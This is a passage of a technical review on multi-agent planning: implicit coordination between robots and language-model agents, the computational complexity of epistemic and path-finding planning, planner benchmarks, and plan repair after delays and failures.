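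The team was at least as fast as a team with simpler reasoning in 93.3% of 600 simulated trials with two to four robots. This figure includes ties in which fetching would not have saved time. When a robot did fetch a teammate, the team finished 169 seconds (20.8%) sooner on average. In one laboratory run, three robots took 115 seconds instead of 199.

These robots all have the same search rule, which includes turning away from an unexpected teammate. Fetching therefore relies on a convention the designers set in advance, as well as on inference. A person who saw a robot appear unexpectedly might walk up to it instead.

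### Language-model agents that predict their partners

Agents that can see a partner often also share information with it and try to predict it, which makes it hard to tell what helps. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated the three. In their experiments a robot and a simulated human do household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Each has its own language-model planner, and neither can tell the other its plans. The researchers could switch three things on or off:

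- **Observing:** an agent in the same room as its partner sees what the partner is doing, for example picking up an apple.
- **Sharing:** agents in the same room pool what they know about the positions and states of objects.
- **Predicting:** before it chooses its own action, an agent has to name its partner's next one.

They ran all eight combinations with four models on 1,000 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first without prediction and then with it:

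| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Sharing | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Observing | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 pairs. Each configuration ran only once, so a two-point difference in any one pair means little, but the consistency across pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

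Observing a partner mainly reduced wasted work, cutting DeepSeek's share of unnecessary rearrangements from 38.2% to 28.1%. Sharing knowledge mainly saved time, shortening Gemini's episodes by 25%. The smallest model did worst when it received shared knowledge without seeing its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell which changes in the house its partner had made.

They attribute the harm from prediction to premature commitment. Suppose two plates have to go to the kitchen. The robot takes one and predicts that the human will take the other, so it treats the second plate as handled and declares itself finished. But the human is on the way to wash a cup and assumes the robot will take the second plate, so it stays on the table. A robot that made no prediction would have relied only on the plate's position and might have gone back for it.

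The other measurements fit this account. Prediction reduced unnecessary work in 11 of the 16 pairs, which suggests that the agents were leaving more to each other. If they had been getting in each other's way, unnecessary work should have increased. But the experiment didn't test the explanation directly. Switching prediction on also lengthened the prompt and added a description of the partner's possible actions, and either change might have affected the planners.

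The predictions were often wrong. Under lenient scoring, an agent got credit for naming either its partner's current action or the next one, so an agent that saw its partner walking could score by answering "navigate" without predicting anything. When only the next action counted, the best model named its type correctly about 35% of the time. Llama planners stayed below 50% even with full information about where everything in the house was.

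Better information raised the prediction accuracy of DeepSeek's robot from 27.9% to 49.0% under lenient scoring, and prediction then lowered success by 2.4 points instead of 7.1.

A Bayesian agent that assigns the tomato a probability of 0.83 still assigns lettuce 0.17, and can revise both probabilities after the next step. The language-model planners had to give a single prediction without a probability. The results are therefore stronger evidence against acting on a single guess than against inferring intentions from actions in general. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that robots treat a prediction as a hypothesis and check it by observation before acting on it.

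### When inference fails

Some actions stay ambiguous for a long time, and an observer may have to act before it knows what its partner intends. How much this matters depends on whether the observer can undo its choice. An agent that wrongly starts on the lettuce loses a few steps, but in Nebel's example a mistake is permanent. If S is heading for v1 but went to v6 because it planned badly, C rules out v1 as S's destination, goes to v2 and powers down, and S can never reach v1.

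Nebel calls the inference "safe abduction", but it is safe only if every agent always makes shortest plans, both overall and in each part of a plan that begins with a change of perspective. The success guarantees of Nebel and colleagues did not depend on the condition about parts. A Bayesian agent with a low β tolerates more mistakes, but it still acts on the most probable allocation, so it can also power down in the wrong place.

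A partner may also fail to notice that a move was a signal. If S goes to v6 and C doesn't use forward induction, C still has no plan it can justify, so S waits in v6 for C to move while C waits in v4. Nebel concludes that all agents have to reason at the same level. Designers can arrange this for robots, but a robot that works with people needs some model of what they believe.

Sometimes an agent can signal its intention only by doing nothing. Suppose C starts in v6 instead of v4. If it were bound for v5, it would go there straight away, so staying put would show that it is bound for v2. But S can't tell a robot that is waiting on purpose from one that hasn't moved yet. Nebel proposes either a visible wait action that counts as much as a move or a step out of the cell and back.

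Agents that infer each other's intentions well can also end up waiting for each other. In a conference abstract also titled *Too Many Cooks* (2020), Wang and colleagues tested agents that could infer their partners' subtasks but couldn't plan jointly. Each often gave way because it expected the other to pass, so neither moved. Agents that ignored their partners sometimes did as well or better, probably because one of them went ahead.

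*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) limits how long such a standoff can last. Its robots have to reach different goals on a grid, and they exchange their rankings of the goals once, at the start. When several want the same goal, each queries its own copy of one language model about which robot should have it. Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both finish within 5 steps if robot 2 gets G, but they need 8 if robot 1 gets it. Each copy can calculate this and choose robot 2.

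Across seven models, the copies agreed at the first attempt in 60.6% to 99.0% of conflicts. When the copies disagree, the robots wait one step and choose again, and if they still disagree, a random draw decides. The model with the least agreement needed the draw in 16.3% of conflicts. The method shortened the average completion time for every model compared with a rule that always favours the lowest-numbered robot. It also reduced unfinished trials from 37 to 9 out of 3,500.

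These robots had an easier problem than most partners do, because they had the same information and knew that the others were copies of the same model. The random draw works even if they predict each other badly. But robots that drew separately could disagree again, so someone has to set up a shared source of randomness beforehand.

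## How much search each approach needs

Agents that agree on a plan before they start usually have an easier search than agents that each plan for the whole group without agreement. Agents that agree first can accept any plan that works, pool what they know, and don't have to check that each agent could have justified its own steps. The advantage is less clear compared with agents that plan only their own actions, because a joint search has to consider combinations of all the agents' actions.

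### Any shared plan will do

In path finding, when the agents know each other's destinations, an algorithm can find a plan, or establish that there is none, in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps the algorithm takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nebel and colleagues take this result from Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis, who showed in 1984 that the number of moves needed grows at most with the cube of the number of cells.

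Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, and deciding whether a plan with at most k moves exists is NP-complete. The decision problem is in NP because one can check a proposed plan quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

A team can avoid this problem by agreeing on a plan in advance. One robot computes any plan that works and sends it to the others. In the corridor, the search can return either the five-move plan or the seven-move one.

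Optimally eager agents don't have this option. Their guarantee of success depends on using shortest plans, and they may have to find a new one after every move.

Suppose four such agents need ten moves. Each agent searches for a plan at the start, making four searches in total. After each of the first nine moves, up to three agents may have to replan, which could add as many as 27 searches. The group may search for a shortest plan up to 31 times, although the later plans are shorter. A team with a joint plan searches only once, and its plan doesn't have to be the shortest.

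The difficulty comes from requiring a shortest plan, not from requiring an eager one. If a plan exists within k moves, so does an eager one, so requiring eagerness makes it no harder to decide whether such a plan exists. It doesn't make the decision easier either, which Nebel and colleagues show by adding an agent that already stands on its destination in an isolated cell. This agent can never move, so every shortest plan counts as eager for it, but it still has to solve the original problem.

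The gap narrows if the team wants to finish in as few moves as possible, because the team then has to solve the NP-hard problem too, though only once. Conservative eager agents avoid the hard search without any agreement, but they may take exponentially many moves.

A designer could also give every robot the same deterministic planner. Robots with the same information would then compute the same plan in polynomial time without exchanging messages. But the choice of planner is a convention set in advance, and it doesn't ensure matching plans if the robots have different information.

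### Sharing private facts removes branches

Suppose four agents have three possible destinations each, and each agent knows only its own. From one agent's point of view, the other three could be heading for 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of destinations. Every partner that reveals its destination divides this number by three:

| Partners whose destination the agent doesn't know | Cases left |
|---|---|
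| 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

Perspective shifts can extend the agent's plan to cover its own three possible destinations too, for a total of 81 cases. *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning* (Engesser and Miller, 2020) gives a smaller example with two agents and two possible destinations each. The agent that moves first knows only two cases are possible, but its policy covers all four.

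The agents have to start moving before they know which of the 27 cases is real, so the same opening moves have to suit all of them. Without this requirement, the task would be to solve 27 separate path-finding problems, which would not be especially hard. Nebel and colleagues prove that the requirement makes bounded plan existence PSPACE-complete. Bounded plan existence asks whether there is a plan that needs at most k actions in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is widely believed to be larger.

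In the proof, they turn logical formulas into maps. One of their examples is:

```
for every x1 there is an x2 such that for every x3:
(x1 or x2 or not x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3)
```

This formula is true, because making x2 true satisfies both brackets whatever x1 and x3 are. On the map, each variable becomes an agent that moves to either a "true" cell or a "false" cell:

- The agents for x1 and x3 could have either cell as their destination, so the plan has to work for both.
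- The agent for x2 is bound for a third cell, which another agent occupies at first. It has to wait in its "true" or "false" cell, and the plan can specify which.
- Each bracket becomes an agent that has to cross this part of the map. It finds a direct route only if at least one of its three terms is true.

All the agents can arrive within a certain number of actions exactly when the formula is true. Uncertainty about a destination corresponds to "for every" in the formula. If the agents shared their destinations, finding a shortest plan would be NP-complete, and finding any plan would take polynomial time.

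Even this short formula requires twelve agents on the map, and Nebel and colleagues doubt that such crowded situations are common. If the number of agents has a fixed value c, their algorithm needs a number of steps that grows with n^(c² + c), where n is the number of cells. It goes through all the arrangements of the agents, of which there are roughly n^c, and looks for stepping stones. From each stepping stone, it solves the remaining problem with one agent fewer, which again involves many arrangements. The bound is polynomial for any given team, but it rises steeply as the team grows:

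| Agents | Growth | Value for 14 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n⁶ | 7.5 million |
| 3 | n¹² | 57 trillion |
| 4 | n²⁰ | 8 × 10²² |

Nebel and colleagues expect the actual running time for two agents to be much lower than this unless the map is complicated. They leave open how hard it is to decide whether a plan of any length exists when the number of agents can vary, but think this is probably PSPACE-complete too. Engesser and Miller incorrectly cite them as having shown it to be NP-complete.

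Sharing facts helps only if somebody knows them. When the glasses are in one of two boxes and neither the woman nor the robot knows which, they gain nothing by sharing what they know, and any plan they agree on still has to branch.

### A joint plan need not convince every agent

Anne's plan to leave a key under the doormat failed as an implicitly coordinated plan because Bob would not know that lifting the mat would work. If Bob has agreed to follow the plan, he will lift the mat anyway. But telling him the plan also tells him where the key is, so it is hard in practice to separate the advantage of agreeing on a plan from the advantage of sharing facts.

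Engesser and Miller show how much computation it takes to check a plan from each agent's perspective. They translate part of epistemic planning into fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, where an action may have several outcomes but the agent always sees which one has occurred.

The translation splits every action into a choice and an application. At the choice, the planner shifts to the perspective of the agent that will act. It marks one of the worlds that this agent can't tell apart from the currently marked one, and treats the selection as a chance event. It then applies the action in the newly marked world. A strong policy must handle every outcome of a chance event, so it must handle every world the agent considers possible.

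In Anne's example, the key is under the mat in world w but not in world v, and w is the actual world. Without a phone call, the planner finds:

| Step | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Choose "Bob reaches under the mat" | Bob can't tell w from v, so either may now be marked |
| Apply it | Bob has the key in w but not in v |

This policy is not strong. With a call, the planner finds:

| Step | Outcome |
|---|---|
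| Choose "Anne calls" | Anne can tell w from v, so only w is marked |
| Apply it | Bob can now tell w from v |
| Choose "Bob reaches under the mat" | Only w is marked |
| Apply it | Bob has the key |

A planner built only to handle chance outcomes can find that Anne needs to call because it represents knowledge through ordinary facts. These facts record what is true in each world, which worlds each agent can tell apart, and which world is marked.

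The translation works only if actions never increase the number of worlds. This restriction keeps the number of possible states finite, so the search always ends. The agents may start with any amount of uncertainty, but the planner has to list every world at the outset. Four agents with three possible destinations each give 81 worlds, which form 3,240 pairs, and the planner needs a fact about each pair for each agent. Engesser and Miller acknowledge that the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own, has far too many possible deals to list.

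When actions in this fragment have no chance outcomes, finding an ordinary strong policy is PSPACE-complete. If each agent must also be able to verify the policy, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input size, and its hardest members provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The perspective shifts cause the increase, because an agent's uncertainty can have the same effect as a chance event.

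This comparison favours the ordinary policy because its planner starts from the actual world. The difference disappears if the actions have chance outcomes anyway, since both problems are then EXPTIME-complete.

### When no algorithm always gives an answer

Epistemic planning is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can correctly report for every problem whether a plan exists. Researchers have studied how far the problem must be restricted to make it decidable, mainly by limiting the preconditions of actions. A precondition has modal depth 0 if it concerns only physical facts, such as whether the key is under the mat. It has depth 1 if it concerns what somebody knows about those facts, and depth 2 if it concerns what somebody knows about somebody's knowledge.

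Planning is decidable if actions' preconditions and effects depend only on physical facts. Earlier work showed that it is undecidable if preconditions have depth 2, or if they have depth 1 and actions can change physical facts. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settles the case in between by proving that preconditions of depth 1 make planning undecidable for two or more agents, even if actions change only what the agents know or believe.

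The proof uses a puzzle with tiles, each of which has one string of digits at the top and another at the bottom. The player may use each tile as often as necessary and has to lay them in a row so that the top and bottom rows read the same:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 01 |
| B | 11 | 1 |

Here, tile A followed by tile B gives 011 in both rows. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether the puzzle has a solution. Achilleos builds a planning problem in which some actions lay tiles by lengthening two chains of possible worlds, and others remove matching digits from the ends of the chains. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

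These results are about ordinary plans, which no agent has to verify from its own perspective. The undecidability therefore comes from planning about knowledge, not from the lack of an agreement. A team that makes a joint plan also faces undecidability if, for example, its goal is to pass on a secret without an eavesdropper learning it. The team can avoid this only by restricting the problem, perhaps by pooling its information and then planning with physical facts alone. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) proposes another restriction, which is to limit how many levels of "she knows that he knows" the planner considers.

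### What planners manage in practice

Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed for the hardest cases grows as problems get larger. Benchmarks show which problems current planners can solve, and so far these are small.

Engesser and Miller tested their translation on corridors with 4 to 14 cells and two to four agents with uncertain destinations. Both their planner and an older one that works directly with possible worlds did well with two agents but took much longer with three or four. The older planner ran out of its 32 GB of memory on the largest problem. The new planner solved it thanks to a standard heuristic that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Without the heuristic, it was slower than the older planner.

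In 2021, Bolander and colleagues extended the test to 22 cells, using their search for implicitly coordinated policies. With four agents and 16 cells, a basic version of their planner was about 43 times as fast as the older planner, which could not solve the three largest problems within 48 hours. Much of the gain came from faster lookup of states the planner had already reached.

The full version of their planner also merges worlds that are equivalent for all the agents. Merging takes extra computation, and it brought no benefit in path finding because different states are never equivalent there. On the largest problem that both planners finished, the full version was only 19 times as fast as the older planner.

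Merging made a much bigger difference when two agents took turns flipping a coin and kept each result to themselves. Without merging, every flip doubles the number of worlds, so 20 flips multiply that number by about a million. The full planner always needed only two worlds, one for heads and one for tails, because earlier results no longer mattered.

Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, tried to learn a heuristic from solved problems. They used a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes graphs as input, to estimate the distance from each state to the goal. They compared search guided by this heuristic with breadth-first search, which examines all shorter plans before any longer ones. Their planner computes one sequence of actions for all the agents and doesn't check it from each agent's perspective,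 so the results also indicate how hard it is to find a joint plan when agents' knowledge matters.

| | Learned heuristic | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems solved | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 |
| States expanded, on average | 64 | 242 |
| Time, on average | 1,001 ms | 922 ms |

The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and cover only problems that both methods solved. The heuristic cut the number of states by almost three quarters but saved no time, because the planner spent roughly four times as long on each state. Briglia and colleagues expect to reduce this overhead by evaluating many states at once, which their planner could not yet do.

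The benefit also varied between domains. In one, the heuristic reduced the average number of states from 610 to 65 and shortened the search. In another, where few sequences of actions reach the goal, it solved 8 of 12 problems, while breadth-first search solved 10.

### Joint search multiplies the possibilities

Agreeing on plans in advance also creates a search problem. In a warehouse with 100 cells, four robots can form 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 arrangements, or about 94 million, while four separate searches would involve only 400 positions. The polynomial-time algorithm for path finding doesn't have to go through all these arrangements, but it depends on the special structure of moving pieces on a graph. Planners for other problems, and those that look for shortest paths, often have no similar way to reduce the search.

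Implicit coordination doesn't avoid this either. Each agent plans for the whole group, so four agents may search the same 94 million arrangements four times. Only agents that leave their partners out of their plans have a much smaller search, and they can miss solutions. In the corridor, C's own shortest plan is to move from v3 to its destination, v2, and stay there, but then S can't get past. Nebel and colleagues point out the same weakness in an earlier continual planner by Brenner and Nebel, in which agents made greedy plans without anticipating what the others would do.

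Many path-finding systems compromise by planning each agent's route separately and then resolving conflicts, which requires the agents to communicate. Brafman and Domshlak analyse a more general compromise, in which the agents first settle their public actions and then fill in the private ones alone. They bound the cost of planning by an expression of this form:

```
f(I) × exp(δ) + exp(δ × ω)
```

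- **I** is the cost of planning for a single agent, taking the most expensive one.
- **f** accounts for the extra work of planning around public actions to which the agent has committed.
- **δ** is the smallest limit on public actions per agent that still allows a solution.
- **ω** is the tree-width of a graph that connects agents whose actions can affect one another. It measures how densely the agents interact. A graph without cycles has a tree-width of 1, however large it is, while a graph that connects everyone to everyone has a tree-width close to the number of agents.

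The number of agents does not appear in either exponent. In the factory example, the second transport agency needs two public actions, loading the package at the depot and unloading it at the factory, and no other agent needs more than one, so δ is 2. The planner doesn't know δ in advance, so it first allows each agent one public action, then two, and so on until it finds a plan.

For each limit, the planner considers every list of public actions and times that an agent might propose. The available times are numbered from 1 to the number of agents multiplied by δ. If each agent has two public actions to choose from, the numbers of possible lists are:

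| Agents | δ | Possible lists per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 72 |
| 10 | 2 | 800 |
| 100 | 2 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 9,968 |
| 3 | 8 | about 243 million |

Increasing the number of agents from 3 to 100 adds much less search than increasing the number of public actions per agent from 2 to 8. Loose coupling therefore keeps the search manageable if each agent has a small planning problem of its own, needs few public actions and interacts with few others.

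More detailed commitments can reduce the search further. Suppose ten agencies could each bring a package to the same depot, and the depot's operator announces only that it needs one by time 3. Any of them might deliver it, so the planner has to consider their choices together, and the graph connects all ten. If the operator also says which agency should deliver and when, each agency has to check only its own arrangement with the depot. The graph is then a star with the depot at the centre, and its tree-width falls from about ten to 1. Each agent has more possible lists to consider, but this is worthwhile if its actions have few public preconditions.

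The bound is not very useful in the corridor, where every move is public and δ is already 3. On a larger map, δ would grow with the distance the robots travel. Brafman and Domshlak also note that if one agent's own problem is about as large as the whole group's, it is probably better to plan for the group as a single entity.

### Postponing part of the search

A complete plan covers many situations that never arise. Suppose the four agents each have three possible destinations and will reveal their actual destinations one at a time in a fixed order. A plan made in advance needs 40 pieces: an opening, then a continuation for each of the 3 possible first announcements, the 9 possible combinations after the second and the 27 after the third. Agents that plan only as far as the next announcement need four pieces, because they work out a continuation only for what they have heard.

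Agents can safely postpone this search if they can undo their mistakes. In path finding with known destinations, they can reverse every move, so they can never make the problem unsolvable. When destinations are uncertain, a robot that powers down in the wrong cell may permanently block another. The agents can rule this out only by checking before each announcement that they could still solve the rest of the problem, which requires much of the search they had postponed.

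### NP-hard does not mean exponential

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems take exponential time. Many researchers used to assume something close to this, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose brackets contain three terms each.

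OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, though still faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it. P versus NP remains open, so we don't know whether a polynomial-time algorithm for finding shortest plans exists.

The new algorithms don't automatically speed up other NP-complete problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that translating a problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that nothing is gained. In path finding, for example, a simple translation has one variable for every combination of agent, cell and move number, or 1,120 variables for four agents, 14 cells and 20 moves. Yet the agents can form only 24,024 arrangements, which an ordinary computer can search directly.

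OpenAI's algorithm brings no practical gain for 3-SAT itself yet either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

| Problem | Assumptions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find any path-finding plan | Known destinations | Polynomial time |
| Is there a path-finding plan with at most k moves? | Known destinations | NP-complete |
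| Is there a path-finding plan with at most k actions in the worst case? | Uncertain destinations, any number of agents | PSPACE-complete |
| The same question | Uncertain destinations, fixed number of agents | Polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with the number of agents |
| Is there a strong policy? | No chance outcomes, and actions never add worlds | PSPACE-complete |
| Is there an implicitly coordinated policy? | No chance outcomes, and actions never add worlds | EXPTIME-complete |
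| Is there a policy of either kind? | Chance outcomes allowed, but actions never add worlds | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is there an epistemic plan? | Preconditions and effects depend only on physical facts | Decidable |
| Is there an epistemic plan? | At least two agents, and preconditions may depend on what agents know | Undecidable |
| Find a joint plan by settling public actions first | Fixed δ and tree-width, and polynomial-time planning for each agent alone | Polynomial time |

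## Coping with delays, failures and new information

Agents make a joint plan on the assumption that every step will work and happen on time. When a truck breaks down or a more urgent job comes in, some steps become impossible, some are delayed, and others can go ahead as planned. The agents have to find out which steps are affected and decide how much of the plan to keep.

### How one failure spreads through a joint plan

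In the factory example, two transport agencies relay a package through a depot to the factory. Suppose the plan also includes two steps that don't need the package. The second agency's truck collects finished goods from the factory, and the factory services a machine. The package might reach the depot 90 minutes late, or it might never get there:

| Step | Agent | Planned time | Package 90 minutes late | Package never arrives |
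|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unload the package at the depot | First agency | 9:00 | 10:30 | Fails |
| Load it at the depot | Second agency | 10:00 | 10:30 | Impossible |
| Unload it at the factory | Second agency | 11:00 | 11:30 | Impossible |
| Make the product | Factory | 12:00 | 12:30 | Impossible |
| Collect finished goods | Second agency | 12:00 | 12:30 | 12:00 |
| Service a machine | Factory | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |

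The plan leaves an hour between the first two steps, which absorbs most of the delay. The other 30 minutes carry over to the later steps for two reasons. The factory makes the product late because it needs the package. Collecting the finished goods doesn't require the package, but the truck that collects them is late because it waited at the depot for the package. If the package never arrives and the truck doesn't wait for it, the truck can collect the goods on time. A delay can therefore disrupt steps that a failure would not affect.

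The second agency may not notice the failure at first. *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček, 2012) defines a weak failure as one where an action doesn't have all its expected effects, and a strong failure as one where an agent can't carry out a planned action because its preconditions don't hold. Here the weak failure happens at 9:00, when the package doesn't appear at the depot. The strong failure happens at 10:00, when the second truck has already driven there and has nothing to load. A convention that obliges the first agency to report its breakdown would give the second agency an hour's notice.

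### Waiting, repairing or replanning

Suppose the first truck breaks down a few kilometres from the depot with the package on board. The simplest response is for the second truck to wait at the depot until a mechanic has fixed the first.

The agents can also repair the plan, keeping as much of it as possible. Komenda and colleagues propose two ways to do this. One, back-on-track repair, looks for the shortest way from the current state to any state the original plan would have passed through, and continues the plan from there. For example, the first agency might send a van to bring the package to the depot, and the second truck would then load it as planned.

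Lazy repair leaves the problem until the end. Each agent carries out the planned actions that are still possible and skips the rest. The agents work out how to deliver the package only after the second truck has collected the finished goods. If something else goes wrong in the meantime, they still need only one new plan.

In full replanning, the agents ignore the old plan. They might decide that the second truck should fetch the package from the broken-down truck and drive it straight to the factory.

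| Response | Computation | Messages | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Almost none | At most a notice of the delay | Every agent that needs the late step, until it happens |
| Back-on-track repair | A search for a way back to the old plan | Those needed to agree on the detour | Agents with no part in the detour, until the plan resumes |
| Lazy repair | One search at the end | None until the end | Agents whose planned actions have become impossible |
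| Full replanning | A search for a whole new plan | Those needed to agree on the new plan | Possibly everyone, until the new plan is ready |

Waiting is a good choice if the delay is short and the agents know it will end. Otherwise, they may wait for a partner that has stopped permanently.

Repair and replanning can also produce plans of different lengths. Moreira (2023), in *Recovery Strategies for Multi-agent Planning in Dynamic Environments*, compares them for a plan of m actions. Repair inserts a patch of b actions after the failure and keeps the rest of the plan, so the total is m + b. Replanning gives a total of m′, which may be larger or smaller than m. For a ten-action plan and a three-action patch, repair gives thirteen actions, while replanning might give nine or sixteen.

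Komenda and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nebel and Koehler, which found that reusing an old plan, as repair does, brings no general advantage in planning time over planning from scratch. Any advantage depends on the particular problem.

### Comparing repair and replanning in simulations

Komenda and colleagues expected repair to reduce the number of messages more reliably than the time taken. This matters for underwater robots, for example, which can carry powerful computers but must communicate over slow, expensive acoustic links.

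They tested this in a logistics problem where three agents, controlling trucks and aeroplanes, have to wait for each other to load and unload packages. The simulator randomly prevented some of the agents' actions, and the agents planned without a central planner. On average, the two kinds of repair needed the following percentages of what replanning needed:

| Method | Messages | Planning time | Time steps executed |
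|---|---|---|---|
| Back-on-track repair | 59% | 54% | 96% |
| Lazy repair | 43% | 51% | 81% |

The results varied widely. Lazy repair needed 11% as many messages in the best case, but up to 132% as many time steps in the worst. The problems were small because the planner could handle plans with at most two coordination points. It also could not search for several alternative states at once, so back-on-track repair had to try them one after another. A better planner might have made back-on-track repair look more efficient.

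Moreira ran a larger comparison with a central planner. It covered three domains, three problems in each, nine failure probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and 30 runs of each strategy in every setting, for a total of 4,860 simulations. After a failure, some of an action's effects were missing. The domains differ in their share of public actions, those that affect or depend on other agents:

| Domain | Public actions | Plan length | Planning time | Number of failures |
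|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites taking pictures | 26–40% | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Trucks and aeroplanes | About 62% | Shorter with replanning | Shorter with repair on larger problems | Lower with replanning |
| Drivers sharing trucks | 88–93% | Shorter with replanning | Shorter with repair | No significant difference |

Moreira takes the lack of a significant difference in the satellite results as confirmation that the strategies perform alike when agents rarely depend on each other, but it is weaker evidence than that. In one satellite problem, repair took 88 actions on average and replanning 81, and a larger sample might show a slight difference between the strategies.

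The two studies agree that repair can save planning time when agents depend closely on each other, but they seem to disagree about plan length, perhaps partly because they measured it differently. Komenda and colleagues counted time steps, in which several agents can act at once, while Moreira counted every agent's actions separately. A repaired plan in which several agents act in parallel can therefore take few time steps but many actions. In Moreira's simulations, longer plans also gave more opportunities for failure, and in four of the nine settings an action was more likely to fail than to succeed.

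Moreira proposes combining the strategies. An agent first tries to repair its own part of the plan, and a central planner replans for the group only if that doesn't work.

*A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents* (da Silva, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way in a simulated hospital. Patrol robots check that rooms are ready, and other robots then disinfect them. The robots handle known problems with stored responses, such as recharging when the battery is low. If a room turns out to be too dirty to disinfect, a central coordinator computes a new plan from scratch, and the mission starts again.

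Da Silva and colleagues tested the robots with and without stored responses, and with and without replanning. They ran each of the four combinations 30 times at each of five problem rates:

| Stored responses | Replanning | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| Yes | No | Under 40% |
| No | Yes | Over 80% |
| Yes | Yes | Just under 80% |

They attribute the small gap between the last two rows mainly to errors in running the simulation, so adding stored responses to replanning didn't help the robots complete more missions. It did reduce planner calls and running time, which matters because robots usually stand idle while the planner works. The experiment doesn't settle whether repair is better than replanning, since the robots looked up their local fixes instead of computing them.

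The simulation also includes a disruption caused by a more urgent task rather than a failure. If an intensive-care room needs disinfecting while all the robots are busy, the coordinator cancels a mission in an ordinary room to free some of them. The cancelled mission later has to start over.

### Leaving part of the plan open

Repair and replanning start from a complete plan, whereas continual planning lets agents begin with an incomplete one and fill in the rest as they learn more. *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments* (Brenner and Nebel, 2009) shows how an agent can decide which parts of the plan to leave open and when to return to them.

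A robot that has to visit every room in an apartment might have a map but not know which doors are open. It will see each room's doors when it enters, so it can plan the details then instead of preparing for every combination of open and closed doors.

To make this possible, Brenner and Nebel introduce assertions. An assertion is an action that an agent can put in its plan but can never carry out. It stands for a part of the plan that the agent can't work out yet, and the designer vouches that this part will be achievable once the preconditions hold. Some of the preconditions are replanning conditions, which usually state that the agent must know something. When these hold, the agent must expand the assertion, replacing it with real actions, unless an earlier step in its plan is about to make the replanning conditions false again.

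The agent repeats three steps until it reaches the goal:

1. It checks its plan. If the plan no longer reaches the goal, or contains an assertion that the agent can now expand, the agent drops the steps that no longer work and plans a new ending.
2. It selects a step that is possible now. If the step is its own, it carries it out. If the step belongs to a partner, it can ask the partner to do it.
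3. It observes the result. If it sees the expected effects, it crosses the step off and updates its picture of the world. Otherwise, it keeps the step in the plan and returns to the first step.

The third step also makes the agent wait for its partners, because a partner's action stays in the plan until the agent sees its effects. If something else invalidates the plan, the agent stops waiting and replans.

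In one of Brenner and Nebel's examples, an agent called MrData wants coffee, and MrChips has to bring it. MrChips doesn't know where the coffee is, and only MrData can open the kitchen door.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| First plan | MrChips plans to ask where the coffee is, fetch it and hand it over. "Fetch the coffee" is an assertion, and its replanning condition is that MrChips knows where the coffee is. |
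| Execution | MrChips asks and waits for the answer. MrData tells it that the coffee is in the kitchen. |
| Check | The replanning condition now holds, so the first plan is no longer valid. |
| Second plan | The planner can't use the assertion any more and has to find real actions. MrData opens the door, and MrChips goes to the kitchen, takes the coffee, returns and hands it over. |
| Execution | MrChips asks MrData to open the door, sees it open and carries on. |

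MrData doesn't have to announce that the door is open, because it can work out that MrChips will see this. If the kitchen turned out to be empty, MrChips would no longer know where the coffee was. It would drop the steps that depended on finding the coffee there, and could use the assertion again to plan another search.

New information can even change what an agent can do. Another robot has to wash the dishes but doesn't know how to operate the dishwasher. It plans to find out the brand, download the manual and then wash the dishes, with an assertion standing in for the washing steps it doesn't know yet. The manual adds new actions to the robot's planning domain, and the robot uses them to expand the assertion.

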